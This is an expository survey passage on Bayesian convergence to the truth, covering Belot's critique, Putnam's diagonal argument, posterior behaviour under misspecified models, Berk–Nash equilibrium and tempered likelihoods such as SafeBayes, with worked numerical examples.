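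An adversary can make this learner switch forever between favouring periodicity and favouring the coin hypothesis. As long as the bits match one of the listed sequences, each bit halves the coin hypothesis's weight but leaves that sequence's weight unchanged, so the learner comes to favour periodicity. The adversary then shows a bit that rules out the heaviest sequence still on the list. Each such bit removes at least 90% of the list's weight but only half of the coin's, so after enough of them the learner favours the coin again.

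For open-minded learners, such sequences are also typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns extending a string of bits, each adding as many as they like. A set of sequences is residual, or topologically large, if the second player can always force the result into it. Here the second player can do so by adding bits on every turn that change the learner's mind twice. The complement of a residual set is meagre, or topologically small. Freedman proved in 1965 that most priors for the infinite die, in this same topological sense, are consistent at only a meagre set of truths.

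The remaining premise is that someone who faces such a problem may reasonably suspect that they will fail. A Bayesian learner cannot suspect this, because by Doob's theorem they must give probability zero to the sequences on which they fail. Belot grants that every other method of judging from finite data has similar failures, and objects only that Bayesians must be certain of avoiding theirs.

### Is topology a guide to doubt?

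Topological size may have nothing to do with how worried a learner should be. In a topologically typical sequence, the frequency of 1s never settles, but keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. The second player can force this by adding a long run of 0s and then a far longer run of 1s on every turn. We don't expect a coin to behave like that, and the set of typical sequences has probability zero under the fair-coin prior.

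In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) use this to argue that the topological standard is self-defeating. If modesty required giving some probability to every topologically large set, everyone would have to take chaotic frequencies seriously before seeing any data, which is itself an extreme opinion. They prefer to measure modesty by whether new facts can bring rival scientific opinions together.

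Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this reply misreads Belot. They take his premise to be that doubt about one's own convergence should sometimes be permissible, so it doesn't matter that requiring such doubt would be absurd. They seem right, since Belot's complaint is that Bayesianism forbids a reasonable modesty. But they also say that a fully convincing version of his argument would have to explain when and why confidence should follow topological size, and nobody has yet done so.

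Huttegger (2015) argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that most of the worry disappears if we take the theorems to be about a large but finite number of observations. After seeing the first million bits, we can tell whether they repeat a block of ten. The failures Belot describes all involve questions that no one could answer from a finite amount of data. This limits the practical importance of the charge, although a learner who assigns a probability to "the sequence is periodic" is still certain of getting it right in the end.

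### Doubt without countable additivity

Doob's proof assumes countable additivity, which means the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti rejected it as a requirement because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The tickets' probabilities would have to add up to one, but equal probabilities add up to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they are zero. A learner who requires additivity only for finite lists can give each ticket probability zero and still be certain that one will win.

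Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that Belot's argument does not work against Bayesians who follow de Finetti in not requiring countable additivity. Such a learner can coherently give positive probability, even probability one, to never reaching the truth about some hypothesis. Nielsen and Stewart extend the point by constructing learners who give positive probability to every topologically large set of sequences on which they would fail.

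*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens to these learners as data arrive. Suppose a learner's prior is 90% an ordinary coin prior and 10% one of Nielsen and Stewart's special distributions, which gives probability one to every topologically large set. The learner initially gives chaotic frequencies probability 0.1. But for each number of bits n, the special distribution puts all its probability on a single string of n bits. Once the data depart from that string, the learner gives the special distribution, and therefore chaotic frequencies, probability zero from then on. This happens on every sequence except one, so if the frequencies are in fact chaotic, the learner almost always becomes certain that they are not.

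The learner can even foresee this. After any finite number of bits, the expected probability of chaos is still 0.1, as the martingale property requires, because the learner assigns a probability of at least 0.1 to the data still matching the special string. But the learner assigns probability zero to the data matching it forever, and so is sure that the probability of chaos will eventually fall to zero.

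Gong and colleagues argue that this is not modesty in any ordinary sense. A learner can't tell being certain of a falsehood from being certain of a truth, so the initial 10% doesn't affect any decision the learner makes after becoming certain. Nielsen and Stewart have another construction that leaves the probabilities of all finite strings unchanged but makes the learner certain, from the start and whatever the data, that the frequencies are chaotic. Mixing it with an ordinary prior keeps the probability of chaos at its initial value forever. So Belot's charge does depend on countable additivity, as Elga says, but these ways of giving it up leave learners with a doubt that they either can't act on once they are certain or can't revise.

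### No computable prior contains every computable truth

A more practical doubt is whether the truth is among the hypotheses at all. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can start with a prior broad enough to cover every pattern that a computer program could generate, so such a method can't remove the doubt by broadening its prior.

If a program can calculate a prior for binary sequences exactly, a second, short program can generate a sequence to which that prior gives probability zero. At each step, the second program calculates the learner's probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. If this is 1/2 or more, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The learner therefore gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, and gives the first n bits together a probability of at most 2^(−n). The whole sequence cannot be more probable than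 its first n bits, so 20 bits are enough to show that its prior probability is below one in a million. Because the bound approaches zero as n grows, the prior probability of the whole sequence must be zero.

The learner in this case either favors the wrong value or is undecided on each bit, so it never does better than guessing. Adding the sequence to the prior does not solve the problem, because another sequence defeats the new prior. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined a prior that gives positive probability to every computable sequence, but no program can calculate it exactly.

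This does not contradict Doob's theorem, because a learner gives their own defeating sequence probability zero. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) study convergence for learners with computable priors. They use algorithmic randomness, a theory of which sequences are typical by standards that a program could specify. Putnam's sequence is atypical by those standards too, for the learner it defeats. But typicality here is relative to the learner's prior, so this does not reassure someone who suspects that the prior is wrong.

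The alternative is to start with fewer hypotheses and add more when someone thinks of them. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, by Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide, traces this idea to the philosopher Abner Shimony, who credited it to Putnam. Shimony thought that a learner should divide probability among the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed, and give some to new ones as they come up. If someone proposes the true hypothesis and it receives positive probability, the learner can then converge to it, as long as later additions don't keep taking that probability away. Until the true hypothesis is added, all the learner's hypotheses are false, and neither Doob's theorem nor Schwartz's applies.

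## What beliefs converge to when every hypothesis is false

When all of a learner's hypotheses are false, statisticians call the model misspecified. The hypotheses' probabilities must still add up to one, and as data accumulate, belief usually concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. Berk (1966) gave the classic proof in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*.

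### The nearest hypothesis

The argument is short for two hypotheses, q₁ and q₂, because each observation simply adds its weight of evidence to the log odds on q₁. If the data are independent draws from a distribution p, the expected addition is

Σ p(x) log [q₁(x)/q₂(x)] = KL(p, q₂) − KL(p, q₁)

By the law of large numbers, the log odds after n observations are roughly n times this difference, so they grow without limit in favour of whichever hypothesis has the smaller divergence. If one hypothesis is true, its divergence is zero, so the learner's beliefs converge to it.

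Suppose a coin is fair but the learner considers only two values for the probability of heads, θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.7. The Kullback–Leibler divergences from the true distribution to these hypotheses are 0.020 and 0.087, so the log odds on 0.4 grow by the difference, 0.067, per toss on average. If the learner starts from even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds on 0.4 rise to about 800 to 1. But in about 14% of runs, 56 or more of the 100 tosses land heads, and the learner favours 0.7. After 1,000 tosses, the learner favours 0.7 in fewer than one run in 2,000.

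Odds of 800 to 1 show only that 0.4 fits the data much better than 0.7. The posterior doesn't show that both are wrong, because Bayes' rule divides by the marginal likelihood, which cancels any poor fit shared by every hypothesis. Someone who kept the marginal likelihoods could compare them with those of a model outside the set. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the data are about 700 million times less probable under θ = 0.4 than under a fair coin.

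"Nearest" refers to KL divergence, which can disagree with ordinary distance. If the true θ is 0.9, then 0.99 is closer to it than 0.8 is, but its divergence is about four times that of 0.8. Each tail, which comes up one time in ten, multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.99 by 20. After 90 heads and 10 tails, those odds have grown about 48,000-fold.

With a continuous range of hypotheses, the proof must also rule out distant ones fitting well by luck. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, do this by assuming that θ lies in a closed and bounded set, that the likelihood varies continuously with θ and never differs too much from the true probabilities, and that the prior density stays above some positive number. The posterior probability of any closed set that excludes the best-fitting values then falls exponentially. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006),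 in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters, under conditions on the size of the model and on the prior. Some such conditions are necessary. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes regressions in which the posterior fails to concentrate on the best fit, though giving the data less weight can fix this.

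### Two hypotheses that fit equally well

Now suppose the learner considers θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6, and the coin is again fair. Both hypotheses have the same divergence from the truth, so the log odds have no drift. Each tail adds log (0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the log odds on 0.4, and each head subtracts 0.405. The log odds follow a random walk, which passes every bound in both directions and returns to zero infinitely often.

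Belief therefore swings forever between near-certainty in 0.4 and near-certainty in 0.6. It spends little time in between, because the walk's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, the learner has a 91% chance of giving one of the two hypotheses a probability above 0.99. Berk called the set of hypotheses on which belief concentrates the asymptotic carrier, and showed by example that belief need not converge within it.

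The learner doesn't expect any of this. By the martingale property, a learner who gives 0.4 a probability of 0.99 must put the chance of that probability ever falling to 0.01 at no more than 1 in 99. In fact, both the fall and the recovery are certain. An observer who saw three such swings, to which the learner gave less than one chance in 900,000, would have good reason to reject the model, but the learner has no third hypothesis to switch to.

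Exact ties are unusual, but near ties behave much like them for a long time. If the second hypothesis is 0.601 instead of 0.6, belief will eventually settle on 0.4, but the drift toward 0.4 takes about a million tosses to exceed the typical random fluctuation.

### Intervals of the wrong width

Even when the best-fitting value is unique and is the quantity the learner wants, the posterior can give the wrong uncertainty about it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution, typically centred on the value of θ that makes the data most probable. Its variance is 1/(nV), where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum.

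For a single parameter, the variance of that centre across repeated samples is S/(nV²), where S is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. This equals the posterior variance if the model is true, because S then equals V, but the two can differ if the model is false.

Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which the learner assumes that observations have variance 1, when their variance is σ². The posterior for the mean centres on the sample average, which is a good estimate. But the posterior's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ = 2, the interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. If σ = 1/2, it contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time and is twice as wide as necessary. More data shrink both widths by the same factor, so the coverage never improves. In general, coverage can come arbitrarily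 close to 0 or to 1.

### A guarantee for predictions

A Bayesian learner has one guarantee that holds even if every hypothesis is false. It concerns log loss, which scores a forecast based on the probability r assigned to the outcome that occurred. The loss is −log r, which is zero when r is 1 and large when r is near 0.

The learner forecasts each observation by averaging the hypotheses' probabilities under the current posterior. These forecasts are the marginal likelihoods of the successive updates, and they multiply to give the marginal likelihood of the whole sequence, as 1/30 and 1/44 did for the ten tosses. Write M for this product, wⱼ for the original prior probability of hypothesis j, and qⱼ for the probability that hypothesis j gives to the whole sequence. M is the sum of all the products wⱼqⱼ, none of which is negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

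M = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … ≥ wₖqₖ

Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

−log M ≤ −log qₖ + log (1/wₖ)

The left side is the learner's total log loss, and −log qₖ is the total log loss of someone who used hypothesis k throughout. So the learner's total exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the log of one over that hypothesis's original prior probability.

With two equally weighted hypotheses, the learner's total log loss over all its forecasts exceeds that of the better hypothesis by at most log 2 = 0.69. With a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, the excess over the best one is at most 6.9, or an average of 0.007 per forecast over a thousand forecasts. The proof uses only the fact that probabilities are not negative. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the data, and the learner doesn't need to know which hypothesis will do best.

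Under a continuous prior, each single value of θ has probability zero, so the bound is infinite, but a similar result holds. For a coin with a Beta(1,1) prior, the excess over the best value of θ in hindsight is at most log(n + 1) after n tosses. In the ten-toss example, the excess was 7.19 − 6.11 = 1.08, below the bound of 2.40.

### Truth, calibration and decisions

The guarantee compares the learner only with the available hypotheses. If they are all bad, the learner may be nearly as bad. In the example with θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6, each hypothesis loses 0.020 more per toss on average than the forecast of a fair coin, and so does the learner in the long run.

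Yet a learner who kept both probabilities at 1/2 would forecast heads with probability 0.5, which is exactly right. Conditioning doesn't allow this, because a single head raises the probability of the 0.6 hypothesis from 1/2 to 0.6. Bayes' rule shifts probability toward the single hypothesis that best fits the data, but here a fixed blend of two false hypotheses gives the correct forecast.

This learner is also badly calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if, among events given a probability of 0.6, about 60% occur. This learner forecasts heads with a probability close to 0.6 for long stretches and close to 0.4 for others, but heads come up half the time in the long run.

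Poor calibration leads to poor decisions. Suppose that before each toss, someone offers the learner a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails, each costing 0.55 and paying 1 if it wins. A learner who is almost sure of 0.6 will buy the heads ticket, and one who is almost sure of 0.4 will buy the tails ticket. Each ticket is worth only 0.5, so the learner loses an average of 0.05 on nearly every toss, forever, without violating the log-loss guarantee.

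A related failure occurs in classification, where the goal is to minimize the number of wrong labels. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a case with a false model in which the posterior fails to concentrate on the best hypothesis, whatever prior probability below 1 that hypothesis has. The bound still holds, so a learner who gives the best hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9 has a total log loss at most 0.11 above that hypothesis's own. Evidently, a learner can achieve good log loss without believing in a good classifier.

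Whether the best fit is useful therefore depends on the decision and on how the model is wrong. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) examines this for minimum distance estimation, which picks the parameter value that brings a model's predictions closest to the data. It identifies a class of priors under which the measure of fit contains all the information in the data that is relevant to a decision. Holding such a prior amounts to believing that the measure captures all the relevant information, and the learner would have to justify that belief separately.

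### Dependent observations

Berk's theorem assumes independent observations from a fixed source. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends the result to dependent observations. It replaces the divergence per observation with a divergence rate, h(θ). This rate is the limit, as n grows, of the KL divergence between the true distribution of the first n observations and the hypothesis's distribution of them, divided by n.

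The main assumption about the data is that each hypothesis's log-likelihood relative to the truth, divided by n, converges to −h(θ), the negative of its divergence rate. Shalizi adds conditions that prevent the prior from giving too much weight to hypotheses whose high divergence rates take a long time to show in their likelihoods. Under all these conditions, the posterior probability of a set of hypotheses goes to zero unless the set contains hypotheses with divergence rates arbitrarily close to the lowest in the model. The extra conditions involve the prior and the true process together, so a learner who doesn't know the true process can't fully check them. Shalizi doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence when the model is false, at least with these methods.

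Shalizi's example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After a 0 or a complete pair of 1s, the next symbol is equally likely to be a 0 or the start of another pair. The hypotheses are Markov chains of every finite order k, which predict the next symbol from the last k symbols. They are all false, because when the last k symbols are all 1s, you can't tell from them whether the run so far is even or odd.

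The best chain with k = 1 gives the next symbol a 0.75 probability of being 1 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0. Its divergence rate is 0.144 per symbol. With k = 2, the rate can get arbitrarily close to 0.087, and longer memories bring it towards zero without ever reaching it. With a suitable prior, the learner therefore abandons each memory length in turn for longer ones. Its beliefs don't converge to any single hypothesis, but its forecasts can still become very good.

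### Bounds for every sequence of data

If outcomes are finite in number and each hypothesis treats them as independent, part of Berk's result holds without any assumption about where the data come from. Let f be the observed frequencies after n observations. The log-likelihood of a hypothesis q is −n KL(f, q) plus a term that is the same for every hypothesis. So the data change the log odds on q₁ against q₂ by exactly

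n [KL(f, q₂) − KL(f, q₁)]

Berk's theorem for two hypotheses follows from the identity when f converges to the true distribution. But the identity holds for any data, even from a source that changes over time.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, prove a general bound on the posterior probability of hypotheses that fit the data worse than the best available one. For any margin ε, consider the hypotheses whose divergence from the observed frequencies exceeds the smallest available by more than ε. Their total posterior probability falls exponentially with the number of observations n, at a rate close to ε, on every sequence for which Bayes' rule remains defined. The bound requires the prior to give the neighbourhood of each hypothesis it covers at least some minimum probability that depends only on the neighbourhood's size.

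Without the margin, the posterior need not concentrate on the hypothesis that fits best. Suppose heads and tails strictly alternate, beginning with a head, and the learner considers θ = 1/4 and θ = 3/4 with equal prior probability. After any odd number of tosses, there has been one more head than tails, so 3/4 fits better. But the odds on it are 3 to 1 after three tosses and still 3 to 1 after 3,000,001.

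This kind of bound is useful when a learner's choices affect the data. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a customer who chooses between two products each period and learns only about the one they buy. The data then have no fixed source, because each choice depends on beliefs shaped by earlier choices.

### Learning from one's own actions

When actions depend on beliefs, a false model can prevent behaviour from ever settling. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studied a monopolist learning about demand. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) works through a version with two possible prices, 2 and 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in more revenue, 68 against 20. The monopolist correctly believes that average sales have the form a − b × price, but considers only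 values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5, which exclude the true values of a = 42 and b = 4.

| Prices charged so far | Best-fitting line | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 2 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |
| Only 10 | for example, 35 − 3.3 × price | 56.8 | 20 |
| 10 in one period out of 36 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A monopolist who has charged only 2 comes to believe that 10 would be better. After enough periods at 10, poor sales make 2 look better. Neither price can last, because charging it produces evidence for switching to the other. If the monopolist's model included the true demand line, the price would converge to the best one.

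In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo show that the share of periods at the high price converges to 1/36. The belief also converges, to a line that makes the two prices look equally good, so small fluctuations can change the choice. The line's predicted sales, 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, are both wrong. In this example the error costs little, since average revenue is 66.7 instead of 68.

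This resting point is an example of what Esponda and Pouzo call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For a single learner, it consists of a belief and a set of action frequencies that satisfy two conditions. Every action the learner takes must be optimal given the belief, and the belief must give probability only to hypotheses whose average KL divergence from the truth, weighted by the action frequencies, is smallest. In games with several players, each player must satisfy both conditions. A Nash equilibrium replaces the second condition with the requirement that beliefs be correct.

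Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. This follows from concentration on the best fit. If the frequencies of the actions settle down, belief moves to the hypotheses that fit best at those frequencies, and the actions must be optimal given that belief. (When several hypotheses tie for the best fit but make different predictions about the actions taken, the definition needs loosening.)

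The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence or identify which equilibrium a learner will reach. Esponda and Pouzo's chapter gives a partial answer for a single learner with finitely many actions and outcomes. An action is stable if it is the only optimal choice under every belief confined to the hypotheses that best fit the action's outcomes. A learner whose initial beliefs are close enough to these will probably settle on that action for good. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence for some models with continuous actions in which a single number summarises the learner's belief.

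### An error that produces its own evidence

Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples comes from a story told by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, responds with praise or criticism, and watches again. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the response has no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the response plus noise. This model leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one.

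Suppose the instructor at first gives honest feedback, praising performances above 0 and criticising those below. The criticised performances average −0.80, and the performances that follow them average 0. The instructor concludes that criticism raises performance by 0.80 and, by the same reasoning, that praise lowers it by 0.80.

Criticism therefore seems better than praise by 1.60, which tempts the instructor to criticise good performances too. Misleading feedback harms the instructor's reputation, and we can set this harm at twice the distance of the performance from 0. At first, it seems worth criticising any performance below 0.80. Doing so changes the averages in both groups, and the cutoff settles at about 0.88. The instructor then criticises 81% of performances and believes that criticism adds 0.33 and praise subtracts 1.43. The apparent advantage of criticism has grown from 1.60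 to 1.77 because the instructor acted on it. If misleading feedback does less harm, the cutoff is higher, and in the limit the instructor only criticises.

More data of the same kind will never correct this belief, because the estimated effects match the average change after each response. The data do contain evidence against the model, which predicts that, among criticised students, those who did better the first time will also do better the second time. They don't, but an instructor who only updates within the model never checks this. Esponda and Pouzo note that an instructor whose model also estimated how much of the first performance carries over would learn that none of it does and that neither response has any effect.

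The mistake in the model can be much smaller than this. Esponda and Pouzo's chapter describes a result of Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii about someone learning their own ability, θ, from successes and failures. With effort a, the probability of success is aθ plus a base rate. The person dislikes effort and exerts it only to learn, so they exert less as they become more certain.

Suppose ability is 0.2, and the person thinks that it is either 0.2 or 0.4 and that the base rate is 0.30 when it is 0.31. At an effort of 0.5, the true probability of success is 0.41. Low ability predicts 0.40 and high ability predicts 0.50, so belief moves towards the truth. At an effort of 0.04, the true probability is 0.318. Low ability predicts 0.308 and high ability predicts 0.316, so high ability fits better even though it is false.

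As the person becomes sure of having low ability, their effort falls and the evidence starts to favour high ability. Their effort also falls as they become sure of having high ability, but then the evidence strengthens the belief. So the person can settle on the false hypothesis that their ability is high, but not on the true one that it is low. An even smaller error in the base rate has the same effect, because effort eventually falls low enough for that error to matter more than ability does.

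### What observed beliefs can rule out

If a Bayesian with a false model can believe such things, it is hard to tell from someone's beliefs whether they follow Bayes' rule. In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) works out which changes of belief could have come from Bayes' rule and some model of the evidence, true or false. As an earlier version, *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, describes the setting, the observer has the advantage of seeing the exact beliefs of a large group of people before and after they receive evidence. These people all start with the same prior and update in the same way, but they may receive different evidence.

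If their model of the evidence is correct, the average posterior must equal the prior, by the martingale property. If the model may be false, it is enough that the prior contains a grain of the average posterior. This means that the prior is a weighted average of the average posterior and some other distribution, with a positive weight on the average posterior. (A slightly more general version of this condition is both necessary and sufficient.)

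For example, suppose everyone starts with a probability of 0.5 for H and ends at 0.9, whatever they observe. This can be consistent with Bayes' rule, even though it looks like bias. They may have thought that a decisive refutation would turn up with probability 8/9 if H were false and never if H were true, which makes its overall probability 4/9. Their prior of 0.5 is then the average of the two possible posteriors, 0 after a refutation and 0.9 without one, weighted by 4/9 and 5/9. When no refutation appears, they move to 0.9. If no such refutation was ever possible, they will all make the same mistake of treating its absence as evidence for H.

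The judges in the witch trials Spee described took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt. Even they could use this defence if they had expected innocent people to show some third sign, though nobody ever showed it.

If the prior gives positive probability to each of finitely many possibilities, the grain condition always holds, so Molavi's result excludes nothing. Much the same is true of a continuous quantity within a closed and bounded range. When the quantity is unbounded, the condition rules out posteriors with heavier tails than the prior. For example, if the prior is normal and the average posterior has much more probability far from the centre, no positive multiple of the average posterior stays below the prior everywhere.

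Molavi concludes that testing for Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many settings. This result depends on letting people expect evidence that never arrives. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, don't allow this, and their condition excludes anyone whose belief moves in the same direction whatever happens. They also consider an observer who asks people beforehand what they expect to believe afterwards. The expected posterior must then equal the prior, and people must not arrive at beliefs they had given zero probability. Someone who starts at 0.5, always ends at 0.9 and had predicted this would fail the first requirement.

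An experimenter can also narrow the possible explanations for strange beliefs by controlling the evidence. Sarnoff's participants could see what the two decks contained, so a Bayesian who understood the task had only one correct answer after each card. Outside the laboratory, an observer rarely knows how people think their evidence arises, and a strange sequence of beliefs may come from a false model as easily as from a faulty updating rule.

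## Giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule does

A learner with a false model usually comes to believe the hypothesis nearest the truth, but their beliefs can first move a long way in the wrong direction. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, shows this happening in linear regression. Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less than it does under Bayes' rule.

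### Too many easy observations

Linear regression predicts a quantity Y from variables X₁, X₂ and so on:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

In the experiment, the learner doesn't know the coefficients β, the noise variance or the number of variables p, which can be anything from 0 to 50. The prior favours small values of p. Under every hypothesis, the noise has the same variance for all observations.

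That assumption is false. A computer generates each observation by tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, Y and all the X's are zero. If it lands tails, the X's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and Y is 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with variance 0.05. The hypothesis nearest to the true distribution in KL divergence has the right four variables, the right coefficients and a noise variance of 0.025, the average of 0 and 0.05. Its predictions of Y from the X's have the smallest possible expected squared error, and they are exactly right whenever the coin lands heads.

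Instead, the posterior moved to hypotheses with more and more variables. Grünwald and van Ommen report that, averaged over 30 runs, the learner's squared error was around three times that of the nearest hypothesis until about 100 observations. The learner also expected its errors to be much smaller than they were. After that, its predictions slowly improved, but recovery took far longer when it could use up to 100 variables. In comparison runs with no easy observations and a constant noise variance of 0.025, the same learner did well with either limit on the number of variables.

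If the number of variables is limited, a known theorem guarantees that the posterior eventually concentrates on the nearest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that without a limit it never would, but experiments can't prove this. The failure is provably permanent in the more artificial classification problem mentioned earlier, from Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. The learner chooses among infinitely many classifiers and assumes that each one makes mistakes at the same rate on all inputs. The best classifier can mislabel 20% of cases while the most probable one continues to mislabel almost 36%, however much data arrive. A learner who averages over the whole posterior can keep mislabelling almost 26%.

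### How bad hypotheses make good forecasts

This is consistent with the log-loss guarantee for false models, under which the learner's total log loss can't be much above that of the nearest hypothesis. The guarantee applies to forecasts averaged over the posterior, and in the regression, as with the fair coin and the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6, a mixture of false hypotheses can forecast better than any one of them.

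For example, suppose all the probable hypotheses have a noise variance of 0.005 but disagree about the coefficients. The coefficients don't matter when the X's are zero, so the averaged forecast for an easy observation is 0 with a variance of only 0.005. For the other observations, suppose the disagreement raises the forecast's variance to 0.15, and its mean is wrong by an average squared distance of 0.1.

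| | Squared error | Log loss per observation, compared with the nearest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest hypothesis | 0.025 | 0 |
| Averaged forecast | 0.075 | 0.20 lower |
| A single probable hypothesis, on average | 0.148 | 13.4 higher |

The averaged forecast has three times the squared error of the nearest hypothesis but a better log loss. It gains 0.80 on each easy observation, because its high confidence there is justified, and loses 0.40 on each of the others. Averaging makes the forecast's variance change with the X's, as the true noise does, although no single hypothesis allows this.

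Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when a learner's forecasts have lower log loss than the nearest hypothesis, because lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. In one run, the learner was more than 30 units ahead after about 90 observations. If the model and prior were right, the probability of beating the true hypothesis by K units would be at most e^(−K), which for 30 units is less than one in ten trillion. A learner who tracks log loss can therefore detect from an improbably large lead that the model or prior is wrong.

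Someone who cares only about log loss has no reason to change anything. The problem affects learners who want to predict Y itself, find out which variables matter, or know how large their errors will be.

### The learning rate

The learning rate, η, is an exponent on the likelihood:

new posterior ∝ old posterior × likelihood^η

A rate η of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. For a coin with a Beta prior, each head or tail adds η rather than 1 to the corresponding count. Starting from Beta(1,1), 7 heads and 3 tails give Beta(8,4) at a rate of 1 and Beta(4.5,2.5) at a rate of 0.5. Lowering the rate from 1 to 0.5 therefore reduces the mean from 0.667 to 0.643 and raises the standard deviation from 0.131 to 0.169.

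In some problems the right rate is obvious. The learner who assumed a variance of 1 when it was really 4 got intervals half as wide as they should be. A rate of 1/4 multiplies the posterior variance by four and corrects them exactly. If the true variance were 1/4, the learner would need a rate of 4. With several parameters, each may need a different correction, so a single rate can't generally fix all the intervals.

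In the regression, the rate has to change where the posterior is centred as well as its width. It can do this by limiting how much bad hypotheses gain from lucky data. When the model is true, the likelihood of a false hypothesis divided by that of the true one averages at most 1 over the possible observations. When the model is false, the divisor is the likelihood of the hypothesis nearest the truth, and the average can exceed 1. For example, if a coin is fair but the model allows only 0.4 and 0.7 as the probability of heads, 0.4 is nearer the truth. A head multiplies the odds on 0.7 against 0.4 by 1.75 and a tail multiplies them by 0.5, so the average multiplier is 1.125. Over 100 tosses, rare runs with many heads raise the average multiplier to about 130,000, although 50 heads and 50 tails would divide the odds by about 800.

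With two hypotheses, such luck rarely matters. But among a huge number of bad hypotheses that fit different accidents in the data, a few will usually be lucky. At a rate of 0.34, the average multiplier in the coin example falls to 1, so the bad hypothesis is no longer expected to gain on the better one. Grünwald and van Ommen show that below a critical rate of this kind, the update is mathematically the same as Bayes' rule applied to a different model that does contain the truth, so the usual convergence theorems apply. Learning slows by a factor of roughly 1/η.

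### Choosing the rate with SafeBayes

The critical rate depends on the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm estimates a suitable rate from the data:

1. List some candidate rates. The main experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For each rate, start from the original prior and go through the observations in order. Before each update, calculate the log loss of every hypothesis on the next observation and average these losses over the current posterior. Add the result to a running total for that rate.
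3. Choose the rate with the lowest total, or the highest such rate if there is a tie.
4. Use the posterior that this rate gives on all the data.

SafeBayes averages the losses of the separate hypotheses, whereas the ordinary log loss scores their averaged forecast. In the invented example, the averaged forecast beats the nearest hypothesis by 0.20 per observation, but the separate hypotheses do worse than it by 13.4 on average. SafeBayes would therefore reject the rate that produced them. Maximising the marginal likelihood chooses the rate by the ordinary log loss, which tends to pick a rate near 1 and so doesn't solve the problem. A second version of SafeBayes scores the single hypothesis whose parameters equal the posterior averages.

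Both versions soon found the right four variables. They needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as in the runs without easy observations. No method could do much better, because half the data carried almost no information about the coefficients. In a related test with polynomials and 100 observations, the chosen rate was about 0.4. In the main experiment, SafeBayes did slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the model was true.

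In a test that always used all 50 variables, SafeBayes surprisingly did better than Bayes' rule even when the noise was constant. The true coefficients were much smaller than the prior suggested, and a lower learning rate gave more weight to the prior's central value of zero, which happened to be nearly right.

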